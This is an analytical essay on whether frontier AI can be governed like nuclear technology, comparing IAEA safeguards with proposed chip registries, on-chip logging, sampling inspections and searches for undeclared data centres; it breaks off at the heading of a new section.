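# Can frontier AI be governed like nuclear technology? The optimistic case

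## The claim, and how nuclear technology was brought under control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, the kind that answer questions, write software and act on a computer for their users. Since 2023 a number of researchers, AI executives and officials have argued that governments can control these models much as they did nuclear technology after 1945. The comparison is appealing because both technologies could bring great benefits and great harm, and because far fewer states have built the bomb than many people feared in the 1960s. It also has determined critics, and whether it supports optimism depends partly on what governments achieved with nuclear technology, which is less than the word "control" suggests.

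### The argument and its advocates

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Only a few organisations can build frontier AI (the developers premise).
2. Frontier AI needs so much computing power, or compute, that outsiders can see it and count it (the visibility premise).
3. The advanced chips that provide this compute depend on a few firms in a few countries (the supply premise).
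4. Leaders share a fear of AI catastrophe strong enough to support restraint (the fear premise).

Therefore governments can monitor and limit frontier AI much as they monitor and limit nuclear technology.

All four premises have nuclear counterparts. Few states have ever been able to produce the explosive material for a bomb. That material has weight, gives off radiation and passes through large plants, so inspectors can measure it. A small group of countries sells the specialised equipment. From 1945 onwards, governments on both sides of the Cold War feared nuclear war. The premises about developers, visibility and supply concern whether control is possible, and the premise about fear concerns whether governments will want it enough to accept its drawbacks.

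Advocates tend to rely on one or two premises and leave the rest unstated. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. A month later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, as a model for governing AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed a similar watchdog. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical-weapons inspectorate, argued that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious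 diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

Researchers focus more on hardware. The political scientist Hatz summarises two typical arguments in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Baker argued in 2023 that an AI treaty could become about as manageable to verify as nuclear arms agreements, if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods early. Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that chips give governments a means of controlling AI that data and algorithms do not, because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain.

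### What it takes to make a frontier model

A frontier model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. At first these numbers are random and the output is gibberish. The developer then feeds in text piece by piece. The model predicts what comes next, and software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of predictions, the parameters hold a great deal of information about language and the subjects of the texts. Further training with worked examples, human ratings and automatically graded tasks turns the predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

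Training a model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Engineers count it in operations, which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers, and call the whole computation a training run. A run of 10^26 operations is large by the standards of recent years. An AI chip, a processor specialised for this work, might sustain 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would need more than 3,000 years to finish the run. Ten thousand chips working together would need about four months and would draw as much electricity as a small town. This need for so many chips and so much electricity is the physical basis of the visibility premise. Developers also need chips after training, because every answer a model gives takes further computation.

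All this work produces a file of parameters. If the developer publishes it, the model becomes open-weight, meaning anyone can download, copy and run it. Uranium cannot be copied like this, and Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues themselves list the release of trained parameters as a limit of the comparison.

### Uranium, plutonium and the bottleneck

A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, whose atoms split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons, which split further atoms. The most important fissile materials are uranium-235 and plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, but it is difficult and expensive because the two isotopes behave almost identically. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* identifies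 this step as the main barrier to producing weapon uranium. A typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to 3.5 to 5 per cent. Weapon designers usually want 90 per cent or more, though a weapon could in principle use any highly enriched uranium, which means uranium at 20 per cent or above.

Reactor fuel is closer to bomb material than these percentages suggest. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Reaching 5 per cent means removing about 860 of the other atoms, and going from there to 90 per cent means removing only about 130 more. The effort is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but most of it does come in the early stage, and the same centrifuges can do both stages. A country with a civilian enrichment plant and a stock of reactor fuel has already done much of what a bomb requires.

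Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, but inside a reactor uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and decays into plutonium-239. A chemical plant must then separate the plutonium from the highly radioactive spent fuel, a process called reprocessing. *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2021) recounts that the United States developed reprocessing during the Second World War and used some of the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb.

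Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can therefore concentrate on two industrial processes, enrichment and reprocessing. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the nuclear comparison misleads more than it helps, but they accept that a bomb requires enrichment or reprocessing and that a frontier model requires advanced chips. Strictly, a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing and can be reused.

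### The agency, the treaty and the exporters

International control came slowly. The physicist Alvin Weinberg called for regulation before a US Senate committee in December 1945, four months after Hiroshima. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control, failed, and the United States kept the technology under tight and almost wholly military control. According to RSIS, it changed course in the 1950s because it feared that excluding commercial and private users would leave it behind. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology under supervision. Eighty-one nations approved the IAEA's statute in October 1956, and the agency was established in July 1957 to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and ensure that they stayed peaceful.

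The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, made supervision a general obligation. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, but agreed not to help others acquire any and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other party renounced nuclear weapons and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. Article 3, as the IAEA explains, requires each of these non-nuclear-weapon states to conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency.

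Exporting countries then added their own rules. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members apply common conditions of sale. The conditions are especially strict for enrichment and reprocessing technology. Under the guidelines in EDAM (2012), a publication of a Turkish research centre, members should authorise a transfer of this technology only if the buyer belongs to the NPT, complies with it fully, and is not under examination by the IAEA's governing board for a breach. The supply premise for AI is modelled on this arrangement, in which a few sellers agree whom to refuse.

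### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the IAEA's system of declarations, accounts, seals, cameras and inspections. The IAEA says they are meant to deter misuse by detecting it early. They cannot physically prevent a state from taking its own uranium.

The process begins when a state declares the type, quantity, location and use of its nuclear material, as the IAEA's *Safeguards Basics* explains. The state also supplies the design of each plant, so that inspectors know where material enters, where it flows and where they can measure it.

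The next step is accounting, in which inspectors count items such as fuel assemblies, take their own measurements, and compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's records. This is the IAEA's basic method, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, with seals and surveillance as complements. Between visits, a broken seal shows that someone has opened a container, and cameras record movements that the accounts should explain. During inspections the agency also checks the seals, reviews the recordings, and can take environmental samples, since nuclear work leaves traces on surfaces. Each year it weighs these findings against everything else it knows about the state and draws a formal conclusion, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*.

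Inspectors use the significant quantity to judge how much missing material matters. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines it as the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium; 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, or about 28 kilograms of metal at 90 per cent enrichment; and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for uranium below 20 per cent enrichment, roughly the amount in 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

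The agency also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts. These estimates determine how often inspectors must check it, since annual checks would be useless for material that could be in a weapon within two weeks. The times are 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, one to three months for spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

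The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that the thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high, because a competent designer could build a bomb with roughly 1 kilogram of plutonium or 3 of uranium-235. The glossary lists ways a state might cheat, including false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another site for the length of an inspection. A state may also take a little at a time. In plants that handle powders and liquids, the accounts never balance perfectly, so small thefts can go undetected within the measurement error.

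### Iraq and the undeclared site

The system's greatest failure was in Iraq, which belonged to the NPT, declared its civilian nuclear work and received inspectors, who checked what it had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large network of nuclear facilities that Iraq had never reported. Some were at the Tuwaitha research centre, which the IAEA already visited, and according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* some of the secret work went on in buildings next to those under inspection. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies cites a contemporary estimate by the physicist David Albright and the journalist Mark Hibbs that Iraq had been about a year from a crude device and perhaps two or three years from a usable arsenal.

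The main cause was the limits on inspections rather than careless inspectors. According to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, the IAEA had limited knowledge of undeclared activity and limited authority to look for it. Safeguards compared a state's declaration with the contents of its declared sites, so they did not cover undeclared sites, which are facilities that a state hides from inspectors.

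Reform took until 1997. The agency could adopt some measures under its existing powers, such as environmental sampling and satellite imagery. The measures that required new legal authority became the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state may choose to accept. According to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*, a state that accepts the agreement must provide information about, and access to, every part of its nuclear fuel cycle, from mines to waste. By the end of June 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states, according to the IAEA.

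Even with these powers, the agency makes only limited claims. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states, 182 of which had the comprehensive agreements that the NPT demands. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states. In 61 others with an Additional Protocol, it could reach a conclusion only about declared material. Many of the remaining states have almost no nuclear material, so the gap is less alarming than it looks. Still, it took the IAEA forty years, a war and a new legal instrument to be able to vouch for the absence of hidden nuclear work in fewer than half the countries under comprehensive safeguards.

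### The record

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared a world of fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. There were four at the time. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT. South Africa built a small arsenal and dismantled it before joining. Dozens of industrial countries that could probably have built a bomb have not done so. The reasons are disputed, and inspectors may deserve only part of the credit.

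The treaty did much less to restrain the states that already had weapons. American and Soviet arsenals grew to tens of thousands of warheads during the Cold War. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were available for use, some 130 more than a year earlier. The world total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. New START, the last treaty that limited the two countries' long-range forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

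North Korea shows that detection can fail to stop a state that is willing to be caught. In 1992 inspectors had difficulty verifying its first declaration, and the IAEA reported the breach. North Korea nevertheless continued its programme, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and expelled the last inspectors in 2009. Outsiders now depend on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic readings, and Georgia Tech points out that observation is no longer continuous once seals and cameras are gone.

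Iran may also leave the NPT. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the treaty's review conference of May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, the third in a row to fail over a regional dispute. In September the IAEA voted for a resolution that favoured taking Iran's alleged breaches to the UN Security Council. Two months later, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran, its Assembly of Experts urged the authorities to consider leaving the treaty and building a deterrent (刁 and 沙达提, 2026, *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*, Xinhua). Members of parliament were debating the same step (Euronews, 2026, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*).

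On this record, nuclear technology is only partly governable. Governments slowed the spread of the bomb and often detected cheating, though sometimes late. They did not abolish the weapon or prevent an arms race between the first countries to build it, and they could not keep a determined state from leaving the treaty. If frontier AI is governable like nuclear technology, we should expect no more control than this. Even that standard may be hard to meet for AI, because slowing its spread helps less if a single failure could be catastrophic.

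### What scholars use the comparison for

The academic literature is more cautious than the public statements of 2023. Hatz searched scholarly databases and the web for English-language work on AI governance that draws explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She found 43 studies that went beyond a passing mention of these and made recommendations. She groups them by the problem they address: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

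Her main finding is that writers use the comparison for different purposes. Some borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues do when they adapt the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers hold back from a bid for AI dominance because each could sabotage the other's project. Others look for warnings. Ord's study of Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, leads him to doubt that a leading AI developer could keep its secrets long enough to pause for safety work. Still others cite the radical proposals of the 1940s to show that governments once seriously considered an international monopoly over a dangerous technology and might do so again.

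None of these uses requires AI to resemble nuclear technology closely, and Hatz defends the comparison on that ground. Even a mismatch can be instructive, because it reveals which nuclear policies would fail. The defence is sound for those uses, but it gives little help to the optimistic argument, which treats nuclear control as a precedent for success and so needs the resemblance to hold at each of its four premises. Hatz also did not set out to test whether the lessons are correct. Some of the writers she reviews warn that nuclear history is a single case, so we cannot observe what would have happened otherwise. She reports that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI", the proposal closest to the optimists' hopes, stress the model's limitations even when they recommend some of its functions.

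## Inspecting computing power the way the IAEA inspects uranium

The best-known plan for governing frontier AI like nuclear technology is an international inspectorate, which its supporters usually call an "IAEA for AI". It depends above all on the visibility premise, because inspectors would count chips and check how they are used, much as IAEA inspectors measure uranium and check where it goes.

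In May 2023 OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for "something like an IAEA" to oversee work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human-level systems. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed that any project above a threshold of capability or compute come under an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits. The three wrote that tracking compute and energy use gave some hope that such a body could work. They saw inspection as a practical alternative to a ban, which they thought would need something like worldwide surveillance and might fail even then.

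### What the nuclear record offers

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is the fullest defence of the idea based on nuclear history. Baker did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI. He examined non-proliferation treaties, treaties limiting American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and nuclear test bans. In each group, the strongest verification system that states widely adopted has had no known major failure. The known failures, Iraq above all, occurred under earlier, weaker systems. Seven states without nuclear weapons pursued them while they belonged to the NPT, and none acquired one before leaving. Baker also found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. States that wanted a bomb mostly relied on hidden plants.

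The IAEA's good record is limited evidence, because few states have tried to cheat its stronger inspection systems. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapon while an Additional Protocol was in effect. The IAEA detected undeclared work there, but Iran's limited cooperation kept the agency from learning the details. These cases are too few to show how much of the record is due to deterrence and how much to few states wanting to cheat.

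Baker calls his conclusion "qualified optimism". He lists states' objections to nuclear inspections, mainly secrecy, cost, and the lack of legal powers and precedents, and argues that with preparation, each could be no harder to overcome for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Governments would need ways to check chips that protect the owners' secrets at an acceptable price. They would also need a modest inspection system early on, with powers they could widen quickly when they wanted to. He bases this on the history of the IAEA, whose safeguards covered only research reactors at first and widened in stages. Changes that needed only a majority vote came quickly, while those that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer.

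### From the chip factory to the inspector

Since 2023, researchers have worked out in some detail how chip inspections might work. Inspections would begin at the factory, where each chip receives a serial number. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry of chips, backed by identity checks on buyers and a record of every transfer. The registry would track chips as nuclear accounts track uranium. Baker sketches how inspectors could check a factory's figures, for instance by comparing its declared output with its purchases of materials and by monitoring shipments at its gates.

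Owners of many chips would declare where the chips are and what they are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) would require this only of those who use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which exempts home computers and small research clusters. It argues that inspectors must establish four things: that operators did the work they declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large data centres are missing from the declarations. The system would be only about as strong as the weakest of these four checks, because a cheat would target whichever is easiest to evade.

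Counting chips does not show how anyone has used them. An inspector can measure how far a sample of uranium has been enriched, but a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same afterwards as one that has forecast the weather. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model, proposes that chips keep a record. During training, each chip's memory holds a portion of the model's parameters. At random moments, about once every ten days in the paper's calculations, software built into the chip would copy this portion to storage and compute its hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. The same data always produce the same hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data. The chip would keep the hash, and the developer would keep the copied parameters and a transcript of the training run, with its data, settings and intermediate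 versions of the model.

Inspectors would choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. They would confirm each chip's number to check that the owner has not secretly sold it. They would also read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit concedes that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's protections, but most such attacks damage the chip, and inspectors could find the damage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also recommends hardware that reveals interference, as an IAEA seal does, over trying to find hardware that nobody can break.

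For every hash, the developer would have to produce a transcript that explains it. Inspectors would re-run randomly chosen stretches of the training run on computers that both sides trust, because repeating all of it would take as much computing power as the original. They would check whether the results roughly agree, since small variations in the hardware make exact agreement unlikely. This is the least settled step. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake results that pass simple versions of the test, and they list better tests among the open research problems.

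Newer designs add other evidence so that inspectors need not rely on the chips alone. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers: security features on the chip, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that record quantities such as power use, programmes for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Inspectors can compare power readings with the declared work. If the chips drew far more electricity than that work can explain, they probably did something else as well. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training from such signals with 95 per cent accuracy on cooperative systems, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to mislead it.

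The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would require its parties to accept continuous on-site verification of chip use, including measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Inspectors would also re-run declared work. The draft cites the IAEA's growing use of round-the-clock surveillance, and American meat plants, which can slaughter animals only when a government inspector is present. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) judge joint monitoring of data-centre entrances highly feasible within two years, because the 1991 START treaty already provided for similar monitoring of missile plants. Inspectors would also install cameras to confirm that nobody adds, removes or alters chips.

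*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026) proposes collecting the evidence outside the chips. A device at the edge of the data centre would hash and timestamp all traffic that enters or leaves, and the operator would later have to show that the declared work matches this record. This would suit rival states, which may distrust each other's chip makers, although both sides would still have to trust the device. The design covers only data centres that inspectors already know about.

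### How many chips an inspector would have to check

Random inspection can work even with a very large stock of chips, because a large secret training run needs so many of them. A developer that broke an agreement by secretly carrying out a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would need about 37,000 chips. This assumes that each chip is rated at 10^15 operations a second but achieves only 35 per cent of that, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one chip would perform about 2.7 × 10^21 operations. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts for each chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw about 50 megawatts.

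Now suppose that the registry lists a million chips (N) and that 37,000 of them (d) took part. A single random check has a 3.7 per cent chance of landing on one of these, and so a 96.3 per cent chance of missing them all. The chance that n checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − d/N)^n

and it reaches 95 per cent at about 80 checks. A run a hundred times smaller needs a hundredth of the chips and about a hundred times as many checks. The bottom row of the table repeats the calculation for a registry of 20 million, which is roughly the world's current stock of advanced AI chips according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*.

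| | Run of 10^26 operations | Run of 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed for 90 days | 37,000 | 370 |
| Power | 50 MW | 0.5 MW |
| Checks for a 95% chance, 1 million chips registered | 80 | 8,100 |
| Checks for a 95% chance, 20 million chips registered | 1,600 | 162,000 |

The calculation assumes that the registry includes every chip in the run, that each of them still holds usable evidence, and that the operator can neither predict nor influence which chips inspectors check. Inspectors could make up for some missing evidence with more checks, about twice as many if only half the chips kept a record. A gap in the registry is much more serious, because no number of checks on registered chips will find an unregistered one.

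Shavit's own formula is similar but allows for the chance that a chip has not yet stored a snapshot. If chips store one every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of those in use will have stored at least one within a month. Snapshots from early in a run don't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped before reaching the legal limit, so he guarantees detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit. He then estimates the staff for a worldwide inspectorate, assuming ten million chips that are each three times as fast as those in the example above. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 10^25 operations within a month of its end, inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year, which would take 232 people if each can check 1,000 a year. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

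Baker also finds the costs comparable. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 field inspections in each of 2019 and 2020, while estimates at the time of his study put the number of large data centres at between 100 and 1,000. He estimates that the interruptions from checking chips would cost 0.006 per cent of world output, compared with 0.002 per cent for nuclear inspections. He says these figures are very rough, but they would have to be wrong by a very wide margin before cost became the main objection.

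The more important limit is that sampling becomes laborious for training runs that need only a few hundred chips, though it is easy for those that occupy tens of thousands. Its usefulness therefore depends on whether the most capable models still require very large runs, which is disputed.

### Which nuclear tools transfer

Besides making random checks, the IAEA compares what states report with what its inspectors find and with other material such as news, satellite images and tips from governments. To go unnoticed, a false declaration has to be consistent with all of these sources. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the agency uses to assess states. Krawec thinks the cross-checking should carry over to AI whether or not the individual tools do.

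Krawec describes three of the tools in detail, and the easiest to copy is a database. The IAEA's software gathers news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts that may concern nuclear work, and analysts then confirm or discard each item. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without anyone's permission, and she rates its feasibility as high. She gives a medium rating to voluntary reporting, in which states tell the IAEA more than the rules require. AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests, and they might agree to add incidents and the results of outside audits. She gives her lowest rating to the itemised inventory that every nuclear plant must submit, because no body has the authority to demand one from data centres.

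This result is awkward for the optimists, since the inventory is central to nuclear safeguards and the database is an aid. Still, the obstacle is legal and political. Chips are physically easier to account for than nuclear powders and liquids, because each chip is a single numbered object and an inspector can check whether it is there.

A common objection is that chips emit no radiation. It has some force, because many IAEA tools measure the nuclear material itself and have no direct equivalent for chips. Baker recounts that when inspectors took samples at three suspected sites in Iran, they found processed uranium particles whose presence Iran struggled to explain. No similar trace would remain in a data centre after its owner removed the chips. The schemes described above create evidence instead, using hashes, seals and logs. This evidence exists only where chip makers or inspectors have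 arranged for it, so the lack of radiation matters little at declared data centres but a good deal at undeclared ones.

### Finding data centres that nobody declares

A chip inspectorate could fail as the IAEA did in Iraq, by checking declared sites while the forbidden work went on elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, divide the inspectorate's work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the third task, the only one that involves chips inspectors don't know about, to fail first as the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks.

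Much of the world's stock of advanced AI chips can already be traced to an owner. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to particular companies. It attributes another 1.1 million to China in general and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, 27 times as many as the large run in the example needs. The chips' locations are harder to trace. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of them, though it looked only for the largest sites and used only public sources.

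Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling machinery that looks out of place on a building of its size. Software by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images and missed all four below that size. Four is a small sample, but the result has a physical explanation: the cooling equipment of smaller sites resembles that of hospitals, hotels and offices. Two of the four missed sites drew 0.5 megawatts, as much as the run of 10^24 operations in the table.

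Electricity records have a similar limit. Estimates from 2023 put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough to examine one by one. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw a large and steady supply, so inspectors must use other means to confirm which sites are data centres. For data centres above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000, among millions of ordinary commercial customers that use similar amounts of power.

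All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. The 37,000 chips in the worked example fall within that range, and even 10,000 chips could complete the same run in about eleven months. The premise that sites are visible is therefore strong for companies that build openly, but weaker for a government prepared to spend heavily on secrecy. The 10-megawatt figure also rests on a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies can presumably see more.

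The nuclear precedent suggests that AI inspectors would need help from intelligence agencies. The IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four states, by Baker's count. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it did so mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence services, and in Iraq it had exceptional powers after a war. An AI inspectorate would probably also depend on information from a few powerful governments, and on whistleblowers. Large data centres have more employees who might talk than small ones do.

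Registering chips as they leave the factory would make inspection easier over time. If no new chips could be secretly sold or smuggled to hidden sites, inspectors would need to search only for chips that predate the agreement, which become less important as they age. Every month without a registry adds to the stock of chips that inspectors would later have to find.

### Auditing how companies use their chips

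Inspection could also begin with companies, before any treaty exists. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes a way to verify a slowdown in which AI companies keep their chips but use fewer of them to make models more capable. In one illustration, a company without restrictions devotes 66 per cent of its compute to improving capabilities. In a slowdown, that share falls to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent of its compute serves customers.

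Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, with the type of chip, the time used and the person or program responsible. Software and human reviewers would sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects. An outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish them first under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later in financial disclosures, where liability for misreporting would give chief executives a personal reason to make sure the numbers were right.

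Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would face heavy pressure to cheat. They estimate that auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent with additional safeguards. They worry most about compute used outside a company's records and about misclassified work, which could happen without conscious deception. They also admit that the boundary between capabilities research and other research is hard to define.

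An error of 6 per cent would be acceptable for checking whether a company had cut its capabilities research from 66 per cent to 20, but far too large for enforcing a ban on particular training runs. If the figure refers to a company's total compute, a company with a million chips could misreport 60,000 of them, more than the 37,000 needed for the large run in the worked example. Such audits can support an agreement on the general pace of development, but a limit on individual models would need the closer inspection that Shavit and others describe.

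### The problem of secrets

Any inspection reveals something about the state being inspected. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this exposure is the main obstacle to arms agreements. Monitoring must show enough to prove that a state is complying without showing so much that it endangers the state's security, and often no arrangement does both. They trace the problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. If they are right, a good detection method can make an agreement less likely when it also exposes what a state most needs to hide.

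Baker argues that negotiators have solved hard versions of this problem before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile beneath a soft cover that hid their design. In 1998, the IAEA reported no substantiated leaks in almost three decades of handling states' confidential information.

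Protecting secrets during inspections is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. An inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one, but anyone who copies a model's parameters has the whole model, and testing a model or re-running its training requires using those parameters. Hashes help by committing a developer to a particular set of data without disclosing it. Baker and colleagues also describe secure computer rooms under joint control. The inspectors would supply and guard the machines so that they could trust the results, and the developer would control everything that left the room, which might be only a pass or a fail. Both sides would have to check the equipment for hidden means of spying or sabotage.

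Little of this is ready for use between rival states. Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature, including on-chip counters that measure computation and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. He cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. By then chip manufacturing may be less concentrated, which would make the mechanisms harder to install. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips would withstand a determined state. Replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at the prices they quote. They think interviews and whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well these would work against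 a government that punishes disclosure.

### What happens after a violation

The IAEA can establish that a state has broken its obligations, but it cannot make the state stop. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) uses Iran as an example. After Iran's secret nuclear programme was exposed in the early 2000s, the agency inspected the sites, found violations and reported them to the UN Security Council. Sanctions and then negotiations led to a deal that took effect in 2016. Iran restricted its nuclear work and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the inspection system had not broken down.

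The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has a similar structure, has had the same difficulty. In 2021 it suspended some of Syria's membership rights for breaking the chemical weapons treaty, but Russia, which holds a veto in the Security Council, obstructed stronger measures. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed its own sanctions, but Wasil reports that the OPCW opened no official investigation. The countries most likely to build frontier AI include permanent members of the Security Council, so an AI inspectorate that referred its cases there would face the same obstacle.

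In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, written as bombs were falling on Iran, Brundage supports an AI inspectorate and thinks that chip supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones. He argues that the inspectorate would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutral fact-finding. The IAEA largely had the access and reputation it needed in Iran, where hardly anyone doubted its main findings, but war came anyway. Inspectors can settle disputes about facts, but Iran's opponents were mainly concerned about its intentions.

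Brundage adds that some facts are much harder to verify than others. Inspectors can measure large-scale enrichment, but they can hardly observe a decision to build a weapon. For AI, he expects inspectors could track the ten largest data centres but would have great difficulty tracking the largest thousand. They might also struggle to tell whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

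The time available for a response is also uncertain. The agreement with Iran was meant to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, to give diplomats time to act. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or less. The 90-day training run in the worked example would give inspectors a reasonable chance to find it and governments some time to react, but a modification to a finished model might leave them no time.

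AI inspectors could have a power that the IAEA lacks. IAEA officials cannot turn off a country's centrifuges, but engineers could in principle design chips that stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed. Ansari places enforcement through hardware among the least mature mechanisms. A government that controlled the licences could shut down a rival's data centres, so Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown.

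## Limiting who may build: a non-proliferation bargain and a treaty to halt

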